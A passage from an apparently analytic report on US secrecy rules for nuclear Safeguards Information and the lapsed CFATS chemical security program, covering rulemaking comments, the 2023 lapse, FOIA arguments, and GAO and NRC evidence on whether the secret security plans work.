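The NRC refused to create an appeal process, which it called cumbersome. It argued that the public could comment on the categories of SGI while the agency was writing the rule. But disputes like the one over Indian Point were rarely about the categories. Both sides could agree that patrol schedules are SGI and still disagree about whether a particular paragraph was.

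The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received only ten comment letters on the 2006 version, according to its 2008 rule. Six came from industry, two from states that regulate some nuclear materials themselves, one from a university and one from an individual. None came from a watchdog or press group, so the second round of comments dealt mainly with cost and procedure.

In *Comments on the Proposed Rule, Protection of Safeguards Information*, a letter from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, Walters (2007) supported keeping security information secret but objected to the expense. He argued that the NRC's analysis had ignored the cost of reviewing documents every ten years, and that 90 days was too little time to comply for licensees that had to start doing full background checks. He asked for at least a year, and the NRC allowed 120 days. He also pointed out that companies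 shipping nuclear material would have to follow the Department of Transportation's secrecy rules as well, sometimes for the same information. The NRC replied that the two sets of rules didn't conflict and that one plan could satisfy both.

Walters also asked how much of the newly protected material had reached the public because the old controls were too weak, a question the watchdogs could have asked too. One would want this evidence for a rule that must impose only the minimum restrictions. The NRC based its case on what an attacker could do with the information, which left the industry with no figure for the benefits to compare with the costs.

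One state predicted that people who challenge licenses, fearing prosecution, would mark too many of their own papers as SGI. It suggested letting them label a filing "may contain safeguards information" until NRC staff had checked it. The NRC declined, reasoning that people would then stop analyzing their documents carefully. It offered advice from its staff and kept the penalties for everyone. The same state wanted a clear right to file SGI under seal in a federal appeal, but the NRC preferred to handle such requests individually, through its own Solicitor. Anyone suing the agency over SGI would therefore need to discuss with the agency's lawyers what the judges could see.

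Neither POGO nor the Nuclear Information and Resource Service named the First Amendment in its comments, though POGO wrote that the NRC had stifled its speech and the Service complained of "gag orders". They relied on the public's right to know, which is a weaker legal argument than a claim about their own speech. The NRC answered the general charge that it was trying to silence critics by citing its authority under section 147 and listing ways to reach the agency, such as letters, petitions and public meetings. It did not discuss whether Congress could constitutionally give it that authority over people who hold no license.

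### Second thoughts in 2026

In 2006 the NRC said its handling requirements for Safeguards Information were "not overly restrictive", and in its 2008 rule it described them as the minimum it found necessary. In June 2026 it called the electronic rules "very restrictive".

The proposal would let staff view SGI over a network. The SGI would stay on a central system and not be copied to individual machines. Draft guidance on encrypted calls would warn staff to turn off recording and automatic transcription, and to take calls only where everyone in earshot is authorized. The NRC argued that cybersecurity has matured since it wrote the rules. It also noted that the isolated computers particularly burden companies designing new reactors, which want engineers to work on security from the start.

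These changes concern computers and telephones, and would not make a guard, a reporter or a neighbor any freer to repeat what the plan contains. But the agency has now acknowledged that a restriction it once certified as the minimum was stricter than the information required. It proposed a change only after 18 years and a presidential order to cut regulatory burdens.

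## What did the chemical facility rules require, and what happened when they expired?

The United States has only a few dozen nuclear power plants, and they are similar. The chemical program, CFATS, covered businesses as varied as refineries, paint makers, farm suppliers and drug companies, so the Department of Homeland Security first had to find out which of them held chemicals a terrorist would want. A hypothetical company that sells cylinders of chlorine to swimming pools shows how the process worked.

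### From a list of chemicals to a risk tier

The department listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest" and set threshold quantities that depended on what an attacker might do with them. The threshold for chlorine was 2,500 pounds because attackers could release it on site, but 500 pounds in portable containers because thieves could carry those away. For some chemical weapons the threshold was 100 grams. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also excluded many small users, for example by not counting propane in tanks of 10,000 pounds or less.

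If the chlorine company held 3,000 pounds in cylinders, it had 60 days to complete an online form called the Top-Screen. The Department of Homeland Security could ask how much chlorine the company stored, how it was stored, who bought it and what security the company had. Filing the form did not put the company in the program, because the department used the threshold only to decide whom to ask. But if the company ignored the form, the department could presume it was high-risk, order it to answer, and then fine it or shut it down.

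Most companies went no further in the process. By 2023 the department had judged about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7 percent, to be high-risk, according to *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Other official counts are 3,300, partly because facilities entered and left the program as their chemical stocks changed. The department placed each high-risk facility in one of four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous.

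Congress exempted some sites, including ports under maritime security rules, military sites and public water systems, regardless of what chemicals they held. A city waterworks could therefore store far more chlorine than its supplier without having to fill in the form.

### The assessment, the plan and the inspection

If the department judged the chlorine company high-risk, the company next had to write a vulnerability assessment. The company might have found that a thief with a forged order could collect cylinders at the loading dock. The department used the assessment to confirm or change the company's tier.

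The company then wrote a site security plan describing how it would meet 18 performance standards on subjects such as the perimeter, access control, cybersecurity and background checks. The department expected more from a Tier 1 facility than from a Tier 4 facility under the same standard. Both documents were kept secret as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI).

Approval took two steps. The department reviewed the plan on paper and, if it looked adequate, authorized it. Inspectors then visited the site, and the department gave final approval only if the plan also proved adequate there. After that, inspectors were supposed to return every two years.

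The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that ran the program in its last years, averaged 160 inspections a month. According to CISA's account in HSToday's *CFATS Expiration* (January 2024), more than a third of those inspections found gaps that the facility then had to address in its plan. Officials told GAO that inspectors had found unmonitored alarm systems, poor control over mislabeled chemicals, and missing background checks.

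When a company broke its plan, the department usually ordered it to correct the problem before imposing any fine. If the company disobeyed, the department could fine it up to $25,000 a day under the original rule. The most severe penalty was an order to stop operating. A company could challenge a serious penalty before a neutral adjudicator, a step the department added after reading comments on its draft.

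### Why the department could not insist on a fence

The 2006 law that created the program barred the department from rejecting a plan because it included or lacked a particular security measure. The department could reject a plan only if the plan as a whole failed to meet the standards. An inspector could tell the chlorine company that it was doing too little to prevent theft, but could not require it to hire a night guard. The NRC, by contrast, can require ten armed responders.

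One reason was that the sites varied. A perimeter fence that makes sense at a fertilizer depot is no use to a laboratory on the fourth floor of a university building, and each company knows its own layout and budget. The other reason was political. Some environmental groups and members of Congress wanted the government to make companies switch to less dangerous chemicals or processes, an approach called inherently safer technology. Chemical companies fought this, and the department read the ban as preventing it from requiring such a switch.

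The program still gave companies a reason to make that switch. A company that reduced or replaced its stock of chlorine could ask the Department of Homeland Security for a new screening and might be released from the program.

The department could also accept an alternative security program, such as one designed by an industry association or local government, if it judged that the program gave equal protection. Any high-risk facility could use one in place of its site security plan, but only Tier 4 facilities could use one in place of the vulnerability assessment.

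In 2014 Congress added a quicker route, called expedited approval, for facilities in Tiers 3 and 4. The department published a list of specific measures that it considered good enough. A company that adopted them certified under penalty of perjury that its plan met the standards, and the department could reject the plan only if it was deficient on its face. GAO found in 2017 that only two of nearly 2,500 eligible facilities had used the option. Many had submitted ordinary plans before it opened, so the count doesn't prove that companies preferred to choose their own measures, but it suggests that few were eager for a checklist.

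### Checking workers against the terrorist watchlist

A chemical company can call a job applicant's former employers and search court records, but it can't search the government's terrorist watchlist. CFATS was the only way many companies could have their workers checked against it. The checks began at the highest-risk sites in December 2015 and expanded to all covered facilities starting in July 2019. They also applied to visitors allowed into restricted areas without an escort.

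A company had four options, according to GAO:

- It could send names and dates of birth to CISA, which compared them with the watchlist continuously.
- It could rely on a check the worker had already passed under another Homeland Security program, such as the one for truckers who carry hazardous materials.
- It could scan a worker's port and shipping credential electronically.
- It could look at a badge from any federal program that repeats such checks. CISA considered this the weakest option, because a guard may not notice that a badge is forged or out of date.

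In an August 2026 letter to GAO, the department said the program had checked about 500,000 people in total and found 13 on the watchlist. The checks cost CISA around $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 for each match over eight years. People are put on the list on suspicion, and neither the letter nor GAO's report indicates what the 13 intended. GAO treated the matches as evidence of a real danger. They are some evidence of that, and the checks may also have deterred some people from applying, but the matches don't show how many attacks the program prevented, if any.

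### One objection in the Senate

The Trump administration proposed eliminating CFATS in 2020, but President Trump signed a three-year renewal that year, a day before the program would have lapsed. In 2023 a bipartisan group of senators proposed extending the program for five years. On July 25 the House passed a two-year extension, H.R. 4470, by 409 votes to 1, Axios reported.

The next day Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Their exchange is in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), named for the bill the Senate was debating.

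Paul said he was "actually for" security at chemical plants, but argued that owners already had reason to protect their property and that insurers had required fences long before 2001. He complained that his committee had held no hearing on whether the program worked. He also objected to its cost, the burden on small companies trying to enter the industry, and what he said was duplication of other federal programs, citing a 2021 GAO report.

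The insurance argument is strongest for damage to the plant itself. An owner loses a great deal if saboteurs burn down his factory, but much less if a thief takes a few cylinders and uses them in another city. Theft was one of the main things the program tried to prevent. Paul had a better point about hearings, since Congress was about to renew the program without a fresh look at its results. There was also some overlap, because three of the four ways to check a worker relied on credentials or checks from other federal programs.

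Large companies such as Dow and BASF wanted the program renewed. Paul said this was because big companies like regulation that keeps out smaller rivals. Eric Byer, who led the chemical distributors' trade association, replied that 98 percent of its members were small businesses and that they valued having someone at CFATS to call, according to 3E, a chemical compliance company. That answers part of Paul's complaint, but a trade association doesn't speak for companies that gave up trying to enter the business.

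A dispute over another bill decided the outcome, not these arguments. Paul offered to let the renewal pass if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would have every new bill scored on how much it repeated existing programs. Peters's committee had approved that act earlier in the year, but he said several other committees had concerns about it and refused to attach it to an unrelated bill. Paul then blocked the renewal.

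The Senate could still have passed the bill by an ordinary vote, which takes longer. It left for its summer break instead, and the program's authority ran out at the end of Thursday, July 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Axios predicted that Congress would probably renew the program in September.

### What the lapse cost, by CISA's estimate

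CISA stated in a notice, now archived as *Disclosure of Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*, that it could no longer require facilities to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or carry out their site security plans. It encouraged them to keep their security in place. Unlike nuclear plans, which are part of a plant's license, the chemical plans depended on a statute with an end date. Each company could now decide how much of its plan to follow.

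CISA officials soon published estimates of the damage, partly to persuade Congress to bring the program back. In late 2023 Kelly Murray, who ran chemical security at the agency, estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals since the lapse and that 36,000 workers had not been checked, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the HSToday article, the agency estimated that the numbers were at least 180 facilities and about 41,000 people, and that hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed.

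These figures look like projections rather than counts. Before the lapse, CISA was checking about 300 new names a day. At that rate it would have reached 36,000 in 120 days and 41,000 in about 137, which roughly fits the dates of the two statements. The agency wrote that all 41,000 now had access to dangerous chemicals, but Quartz reported that companies had been submitting the names of prospective employees, some of whom were presumably never hired. If watchlist matches had continued at the old rate of 13 in 500,000, about one of the 41,000 would have matched.

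The estimate of missed security gaps is easier to defend because it is based on what inspectors had been finding. At 160 inspections a month, CISA would have carried out some 6,000 more between the lapse and September 2026. If a third of those had found gaps, as before, that would be about 2,000 inspections. A third is a generous assumption, since companies that had already passed one or two inspections might have had fewer problems the next time.

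CISA also claimed that the program had improved security at high-risk facilities by an average of nearly 60 percent, but did not explain how it measured this. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, used a similar figure when it urged Congress to renew the program, but described it as an increase in security measures, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. A site with 60 percent more cameras, for example, is not necessarily more secure.

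Nobody seems to have tested these claims since. In June 2026 CISA officials told GAO that the agency had not assessed how ending the program affected security. GAO tried to examine the old inspection data itself and found that CISA no longer kept it in a reliable, readily usable form. So there is no good evidence on whether companies kept their guards and alarms, as Paul predicted. GAO's report describes no attack on a chemical plant since 2023, but this only weakly supports Paul, because such attacks were also very rare while the program existed.

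GAO relied on interviews with CISA officials, three trade associations and six companies, all of which had dealt with the program. They agreed that losing the watchlist checks was the biggest problem. GAO cautioned that the industry interviews might not represent the views of other companies. It also chose the six companies from the list of regulated facilities, so it did not hear from any company that CFATS had kept out of the business.

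### Attempts to bring it back, and ChemLock

Byer said in ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) that by January 2024 Paul was still the main obstacle and had shown little interest in discussing the program. The House bill died when that Congress ended a year later. Paul then became chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the program. In *CFATS is Dead*, published in his specialist newsletter, Patrick Coyle concluded that Congress would not renew the program.

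He has been right so far. No renewal bill appears to have advanced in 2025 or 2026. The department confirmed in its August 2026 letter to GAO that it no longer had the authority. In November, CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the program had not returned.

Coyle suggested that supporters try to expand ChemLock instead. CISA started this voluntary program in November 2021, while CFATS was still running, and offers free security assessments, training and exercises, according to CISA's *Launch of Voluntary Chemical Security Program* (2021). The chlorine company could ask for an assessment and ignore the result. Coyle warned that ChemLock's budget would be easy to cut because Congress had never specifically authorized the program. He also proposed protecting companies that met a minimum standard from some lawsuits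 after a terrorist attack, which would give them a reason to join without costing the government much.

The administration's budget summary for 2026 removed $40 million and 178 positions from chemical security and proposed eliminating ChemLock, according to Coyle's blog, Chemical Facility Security News (2026). ChemLock survived in a reduced form. CISA announced an introductory class in January 2026, and in June it asked for comments on new sign-up forms, as PolicyRisk's *Homeland Security Wants Feedback on New ChemLock Forms* (2026) reported. CISA expected about 300 respondents for the registration form, less than a tenth of the number of facilities CFATS had covered.

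CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. The companies GAO interviewed said they had lost contacts who knew their sites and with whom they could discuss weaknesses without fear of punishment. One recalled that when an illegal campfire spread to its perimeter fence, its CISA contact had brought together the police, the fire department and the railroad that owned the adjoining land. The company said it would not have known whom to call without that help.

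In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have workers checked against the watchlist, and ask Congress for the power if necessary. The department refused, citing the legal and privacy problems of collecting personal details and the resources it would need. It argued that ChemLock and its other help for companies already met the intent of the recommendation and asked GAO to mark the recommendation as implemented, but GAO kept it open.

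## How did the chemical program keep its security information secret?

When CFATS expired, chemical companies no longer had to carry out their site security plans, but it is less clear whether they became free to disclose them. Since 2007, a federal secrecy rule had covered the companies, their employees and anyone else who obtained a copy of a plan. The government still holds the files.

The Department of Homeland Security required chemical companies to keep their security information secret through its own regulation, 6 CFR 27.400. In 2014 Congress replaced a short provision of the 2006 law with section 623 of title 6, U.S. Code (2023), which gave the program's assessments, plans and related records the same protection from public disclosure as similar records about ports. The section exempted them from FOIA and let the department share them with state and local officials and members of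 Congress. But it did not require a company to keep its own plan secret, as Coyle pointed out in his newsletter. Section 147, by contrast, requires the NRC to prohibit disclosure of nuclear security details.

### What counted as CVI

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) lists nine categories:

- vulnerability assessments
- site security plans
- documents about the department's review of either one, including its letters of approval
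- alternative security programs
- documents about inspections and audits
- records that the program required a facility to create or keep
- sensitive parts of the department's orders, notices and letters
- information from the screening stage, including the Top-Screen form and the decision that a facility was high-risk
- other information developed for chemical security that the Secretary of Homeland Security judged similar to the first eight categories

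The department's 2006 draft defined the ninth category more broadly, as any other information that the Secretary thought deserved protection. A commenter asked the department to delete the category. The department refused because it expected to come across sensitive information that it had not foreseen, but the adopted text required the information to resemble the other eight categories.

The first eight categories covered documents by type, so a site security plan was CVI without any finding that releasing it would help an attacker. For SGI, by contrast, the law requires a finding of harm.

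Whether information counted as CVI depended mostly on where it came from. According to the program's handling manual, CISA's *Safeguarding Information Designated as Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2008), documents a company wrote before the department judged it high-risk were not CVI, except for the Top-Screen. Documents it wrote to comply with other laws were not CVI either. For example, if the chlorine company's inventory sheet showed 3,000 pounds in cylinders, the sheet would be an ordinary business record, but the Top-Screen containing the same number would be CVI. Anyone who found a fact in a public source could also use it freely, even if a protected document contained the same fact.

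### Who had to protect it

The regulation applied to two groups of "covered persons". The first was people with a need to know, such as the company's security staff. The second was everyone who gained access to "what they know or should reasonably know constitutes CVI". A reporter who received a site security plan in the mail would have been in the second group, because every page was supposed to carry a warning.

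Covered persons had to lock the information up, share it only with people who had a need to know, and destroy it when they no longer needed it for security work. They had to refer requests from anyone else to the government and promptly report any leak they learned of. A person who received an unmarked document had to mark it and tell the sender. A person who received the information in conversation had to make reasonable efforts to write it down and mark the result, which created another document containing the secret.

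A person had a need to know specific CVI if they required it to do security work that the department had approved, to train or supervise people who did that work, or to give technical or legal advice about it. Federal employees qualified if their duties required access. The department could make exceptions.

People with a need to know also had to become Authorized Users by taking online training, after which they received an identification number. The government estimated that this took half an hour. In 2022, the program's last full year, 14,252 people applied. The department could also have required background checks, but the 2008 manual did not. By contrast, most people who want to see SGI must pass an FBI check.

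The manual's handling rules were also fairly relaxed. Users could store CVI in a locked desk drawer. They could send it by ordinary fax if they checked that someone was waiting to receive it, or by email as an encrypted or password-protected attachment.

Police and firefighters needed some of this information before an emergency. A department inspector decided whether a local official had a need to know, and the official and the company then agreed on which pages the official would see and how. The manual encouraged companies to give responders a separate document without CVI where possible, because it would be easier to use and share. In an emergency, a company could share CVI first and report the disclosure afterward.

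### What the critics wanted in 2007

Several commenters on the draft thought that so much secrecy would weaken enforcement and make the program less credible. The Department of Homeland Security gave two main reasons for the secrecy in April 2007. Terrorists could exploit the weaknesses described in CVI, and companies would be more truthful if they trusted the government not to expose what they submitted. The second reason justifies silence by the government but not a ban on companies revealing their own information, since a company that worries about exposure can say nothing. The ban on companies and their staff therefore depends on the first reason.

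One commenter asked the department to cover spoken information too, since the draft was ambiguous. The department agreed, reasoning that a disclosure does the same harm whether it is spoken or written. After that change, an employee could violate the rule by describing the chlorine company's weak loading dock at a town meeting.

The department also concluded that its rule overrode conflicting state right-to-know laws. The 2006 law supported this conclusion by barring state and local officials from disclosing protected information they received under state law. But the department left federal environmental disclosure laws in place, including the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to report hazardous chemicals to local authorities. Neighbors could therefore still learn that a facility held chlorine, although its security plan remained secret.

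When the Environmental Protection Agency was writing a rule on giving chemical hazard information to people living within six miles of a facility, some commenters objected that they would have to reveal CVI. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2024), the agency replied more than seven months after the program expired, but as though it still existed.

As a compromise, another commenter proposed that the department publish the letter approving each site security plan, with anything sensitive removed, so that people living near chemical plants could at least see that someone had checked. The department answered that it did not intend to notify the public about local chemical facilities for the time being, but would keep considering the question. Its regulation then listed approval letters as CVI. The request was reasonable, since the letters could have shown that a plant had met the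 standards without describing its alarms. Keeping them secret also stopped neighbors from finding out that a plant had no approval, which would have been useful to them and possibly to an attacker.

Many commenters wanted protection for workers who reported security problems. The department said the 2006 law gave it no authority to provide this, and offered to set up a telephone line for anonymous reports. The 2014 law prohibited retaliation against workers who reported violations to the department. Neither measure helped workers who wanted to go to a newspaper because the department had not responded to their reports.

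### In court, and the penalties

Congress required the government to treat CVI as if it were classified in enforcement cases. A company fighting a fine could see the CVI it needed for its defense only if the department agreed, and the department could first require a background check for the company's lawyer. In court, the government could privately ask the judge to let it remove protected details from the evidence, or replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. The judge had to agree if the substitute was enough for the defense. If the judge refused, the government could appeal immediately. The department borrowed much of this procedure from a statute on support for terrorist organizations.

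The regulation went further than the law by making CVI unavailable in unrelated lawsuits unless the Secretary chose to release it. One commenter warned that this would halt injury claims by workers, who have to show which substance harmed them. The department replied that the name of a chemical would not necessarily be CVI and that the Secretary could always make an exception. Another commenter said nothing in the law let the department write binding rules for judges. The department answered that Congress's concern about enforcement cases extended to other litigation. This justification is weak because Congress had mentioned only enforcement cases.

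The rule set no criminal penalty. Some commenters wanted tougher consequences, but the department thought civil penalties were a sufficient deterrent. The department could also order someone to retrieve leaked CVI or to stop disclosing it. The regulation described any violation as grounds for a civil penalty, but the 2014 statute imposed fines mainly on people who had disobeyed an order, so an employee who leaked once would probably have received an order first, and a fine only if she ignored it.

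### Why the department thought FOIA did not apply

FOIA's Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold records that another statute protects. In 2007, the exemption applied only if the other statute left the agency no discretion to release the records, set criteria for withholding them, or identified particular types of records to withhold. The 2006 chemical law did not mention FOIA. It gave chemical information the same protection as port security information, which "is not required to be disclosed" under the maritime statute. That wording arguably left some discretion, because an agency that isn't required to disclose something might still choose to.

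The department got around this by pointing out that the government treated port security information as Sensitive Security Information. The statute for that category orders the government to prohibit disclosure, and a federal court in California had read the order as absolute. If a court rejected this reasoning, the department would argue that the 2006 law described the protected records specifically enough to qualify by the other route.

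The department's last argument relied on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Since 1981, some courts had read these words broadly enough to cover internal records whose release would help people break the law. The department thought CVI would qualify as "homeland security information".

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2011 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. Glen Milner, a Washington state resident, had asked for maps and data showing how far an explosion at a nearby naval ammunition depot might reach. The Navy refused under Exemption 2, saying the maps could help someone plan an attack. The Court ruled against the Navy 8–1, holding that the exemption covers only records about employee relations and human resources. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the government could still classify sensitive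 information or ask Congress for a statute that met Exemption 3. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the Court should keep the broader reading because courts and agencies had relied on it for 30 years.

A chemical company's site security plan is clearly not a personnel record, so *Milner* ruled out the last of the department's three arguments but not the two based on Exemption 3. Congress largely settled the matter in 2014 with section 623, under which FOIA "shall not apply" to the protected information, but the law was temporary.

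### CVI and SGI compared

It was easier to make a document CVI than to make it SGI, and less dangerous to leak it.

| | SGI (nuclear) | CVI (chemical) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, 1980 | Section 550 of the 2007 appropriations act, then 6 U.S.C. 623 from 2014 |
| Harm finding | Required; the NRC made it once for every category | None for the first eight categories; the Secretary had to find similarity for the ninth |
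| Persons bound | Anyone who produces, receives or acquires it | Anyone with a need to know, and anyone who gains access to what they know or should know is CVI |
| Penalties | Civil penalties; up to two years in prison for a willful violation, or 20 with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Civil penalties and orders; no criminal penalty |
| Court use | In licensing cases the presiding officer settles disputes over access; the NRC handles requests to file under seal in federal appeals one at a time | Treated as classified in enforcement cases; unavailable in other cases unless the Secretary allowed it |
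| End date | None | July 27, 2023 |

### Does anyone still have to keep CVI secret?

CISA has been inconsistent about whether the secrecy rule still applies since CFATS expired. In its first notice, reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023), CISA announced that about 3,300 facilities were "no longer bound" by the CFATS regulation, which includes the secrecy rule. At the top of an archived page, CISA states that it cannot enforce the regulation, but further down it still warns that covered persons "must comply" and could face civil penalties. On another page, *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*, CISA says it "expects" people who have CVI to protect it, but cites no penalty or law that would oblige them to.

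The most formal statement came in November 2024, when CISA proposed to renew the application form for Authorized Users. *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) says that the regulation, including its information protection requirements, "is inactive due to the lapse in authority". CISA still protects its own CFATS files as CVI, and only Authorized Users with a need to know may see them.

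CISA no longer relies on section 623 for those files. It now cites 6 U.S.C. 652(e)(1)(J), which directs the agency to protect material it receives from unauthorized disclosure and to use it only for official duties. That provision may be a sound basis for controlling CISA's own staff, but it doesn't refer to companies, their former employees or reporters. It also doesn't mention FOIA, so someone who requested an old site security plan could argue that it doesn't meet Exemption 3. CISA might then try other exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

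The better reading is that the federal duty to keep this information secret has ended for everyone outside the government. The U.S. Code's note to section 623 describes the "authority provided under this section to terminate on July 27, 2023". One could argue that only the government's authority ended and that existing documents are still protected, because the section separately commanded that this information "shall be given protections". But another note in the Code refers to the "termination of section", and Congress included no clause that kept the secrecy rule in force for old documents. CISA's decision to stop citing section 623 also weakens the argument.

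The government could in principle still pursue someone who leaked CVI before the expiry, for example in June 2023, because under a general federal statute, 1 U.S.C. 109, the end of a temporary law does not cancel penalties incurred while it was in force. A leak in August 2023 would have broken no CFATS rule.

The chlorine company could probably publish its old site security plan today, though it would have little reason to. A former employee might still be bound by a confidentiality agreement with the company or by trade secret law. A county sheriff with a copy might have to consider the state's public records law, which the federal program used to override. Many states exempt security plans from disclosure, but that protection now depends on state law.

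CISA was still counting on Congress to revive the program. It had left its estimate of 20,000 new Authorized Users a year unchanged, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Publishes CVI 60-day ICR Renewal Notice* (2024), and that figure made sense only if the program came back. The White House budget office approved the form anyway in May 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA’s Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information ICR* (2025).

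New information has no CVI protection. Coyle's *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information* explained that CISA never applied CVI to what companies tell it under ChemLock, its voluntary program, because it believed it lacked the statutory authority. He suggested that Congress extend the CVI rules to ChemLock and presume that local responders and congressional staff have a need to know. The rules for most kinds of controlled unclassified information bind only agencies and their contractors. Coyle described CVI as the one kind whose rules bind regulated companies, but the rules for SGI and Sensitive Security Information also bind them.

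Congress would also have to pay for a secure computer system, since CISA had no suitable one for ChemLock. According to Coyle, the CFATS system had one known intrusion in more than 15 years, and no one has identified any CVI that the intrusion exposed. The intrusion happened in January 2024, six months after the secrecy rule lapsed, when CISA still had the companies' files.

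## Do secret security plans work, and who outside the regulator can check them?

The public can't read the plans, so most of the evidence on whether they work comes from official summaries. The NRC reports each year on its mock attacks, and GAO, which can read protected files, has audited both the nuclear and chemical programs.

### Two failures in 33 exercises

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to report its mock-attack results to Congress every year. The *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* (NRC 2026), sent on June 16, covers 18 mock-attack inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a facility that handles highly enriched uranium. Each inspection should have included two exercises, but bad weather canceled two and a lapse in federal funding canceled a third.

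| Outcome | Exercises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 30 | The guards carried out the approved strategy successfully |
| Marginal | 1 | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it first |
| Ineffective | 2 | The plant did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively |
| Indeterminate | 0 | Something went wrong with the exercise, so nobody could judge the result |

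The failure rate was about 6 percent. There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two a year. The NRC rated the findings from all eight "Green", meaning very low security significance. The agency may have had good reasons for giving failed defenses that rating, but the details are in an enclosure that the public can't see.

Results from the NRC's other inspections are also hard to interpret. Security findings of all kinds fell 48 percent in 2025, to 64. Plants may have improved, but inspectors may also have missed more, because the agency completed fewer inspections than in 2024 and from June told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant was performing badly.

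Results in the 1990s were much worse. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, wrote that the NRC had tested 57 of 68 plants by 1998 and that 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers. Lyman, a longtime critic of the agency, agrees that security has improved significantly since then. The two failure rates aren't strictly comparable, because he counted plants and the NRC now counts exercises. But plants now face a larger mock force than in the 1990s, which makes the improvement more impressive.

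The figures will become less independent after the 2026–2028 round of inspections, when the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that each company runs itself. Lyman considers this legally dubious, since Congress wrote NRC-run exercises into law in 2005. The industry made a similar proposal before 2001, and David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, dismissed it as a rubber stamp. Companies have their own reasons to find weaknesses, but outsiders could not tell if one made its test too easy.

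### What GAO saw at the plants

For GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), auditors watched three mock-attack inspections at two sites, visited four other plants, and read a sample of NRC inspection reports. Four of the nine mock-attack reports described problems, as did 12 of the 18 reports on routine inspections.

At one site, attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, though it was unclear whether the guards had already "shot" them. GAO called the site's ability to defend itself "at best questionable". NRC inspectors stayed until the company had installed more equipment. The company told GAO it spent $37 million on security over the next six months, and the site passed a second inspection. The case is probably the best public evidence that the exercises improve security. It also shows that reviewing plans on paper can miss weaknesses, because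 the NRC had already approved every plant's new plan.

GAO also found flaws in the exercises that could make plants' security look better than it was. At one inspection, an employee's gestures may have revealed which targets the attackers would try to reach. At another, guards could see attackers taking up positions before the exercise began. The exercises followed the same daily schedule, and at one site some of the controllers who refereed them were volunteers with no security background.

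The audit also found that when the NRC wrote the 2003 version of the design basis threat, its staff dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected, partly because of the cost of defending against them. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use. The commissioners had no written criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to face.

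NRC officials told GAO that the staff made the changes because of further analysis, not industry pressure. GAO noted that the intelligence had not changed and concluded that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence. POGO's Brian went further in testimony to a House subcommittee, calling GAO's report "shocking" and saying it detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. Outsiders can't settle the question because the list of weapons is SGI.

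### Years without an approved chemical plan

In December 2011 Fox News published an internal memo by the new director of the CFATS office. According to Security Magazine, the memo showed that the office had not approved any site security plans or inspected any facilities for compliance. By then the program was more than four years old.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) reported that the department had dedicated about $442 million to the program since 2007 and still had about 3,120 plans to review, which would take an estimated seven to nine more years. One cause of the delay was that reviewers had treated the 18 performance standards as a checklist, contrary to the intent of the law. Later, specialists reviewed each plan one after another, and plans piled up waiting for a single quality reviewer.

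The office switched to reviewing plans in teams, and approvals eventually sped up. As of June 30, 2014, the department had not inspected 3,972 of 4,011 facilities for compliance, according to a congressional report that Insurance Journal (2014) covered. The Washington Times (2015) reported that only about 900 plans remained by April 2015 and that GAO expected the office to finish them within 12 months.

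The risk scores were also incomplete. The department was supposed to combine three estimates for each facility: how likely an attack was, how likely it was to succeed, and how much harm it would do. GAO found in 2013 that the scores left out the likelihood of an attack for about 90 percent of facilities and the likelihood of success for all of them. A warehouse would have received the same score whether it had broken locks or armed guards.

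The department had collected answers about each company's weaknesses, but officials chose not to use them because they had noticed companies overstating or understating the facts. In 2015 GAO checked other information that companies supplied, the distance at which a toxic release could seriously hurt people, and estimated from a sample that 44 percent of about 6,400 facilities had misreported it.

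Companies often supplied unreliable information even with the secrecy that the department had argued would make them more truthful. They may have misunderstood the online forms, and their answers could have been worse without secrecy, but secrecy was clearly not enough to produce accurate information. The department later began checking the answers, which helped, according to HSToday.

Some companies also failed to carry out their approved plans on time. In the 2015 audit, GAO found that 34 of 69 inspected facilities had missed deadlines for one or more measures.

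### What "nearly 60 percent" measures

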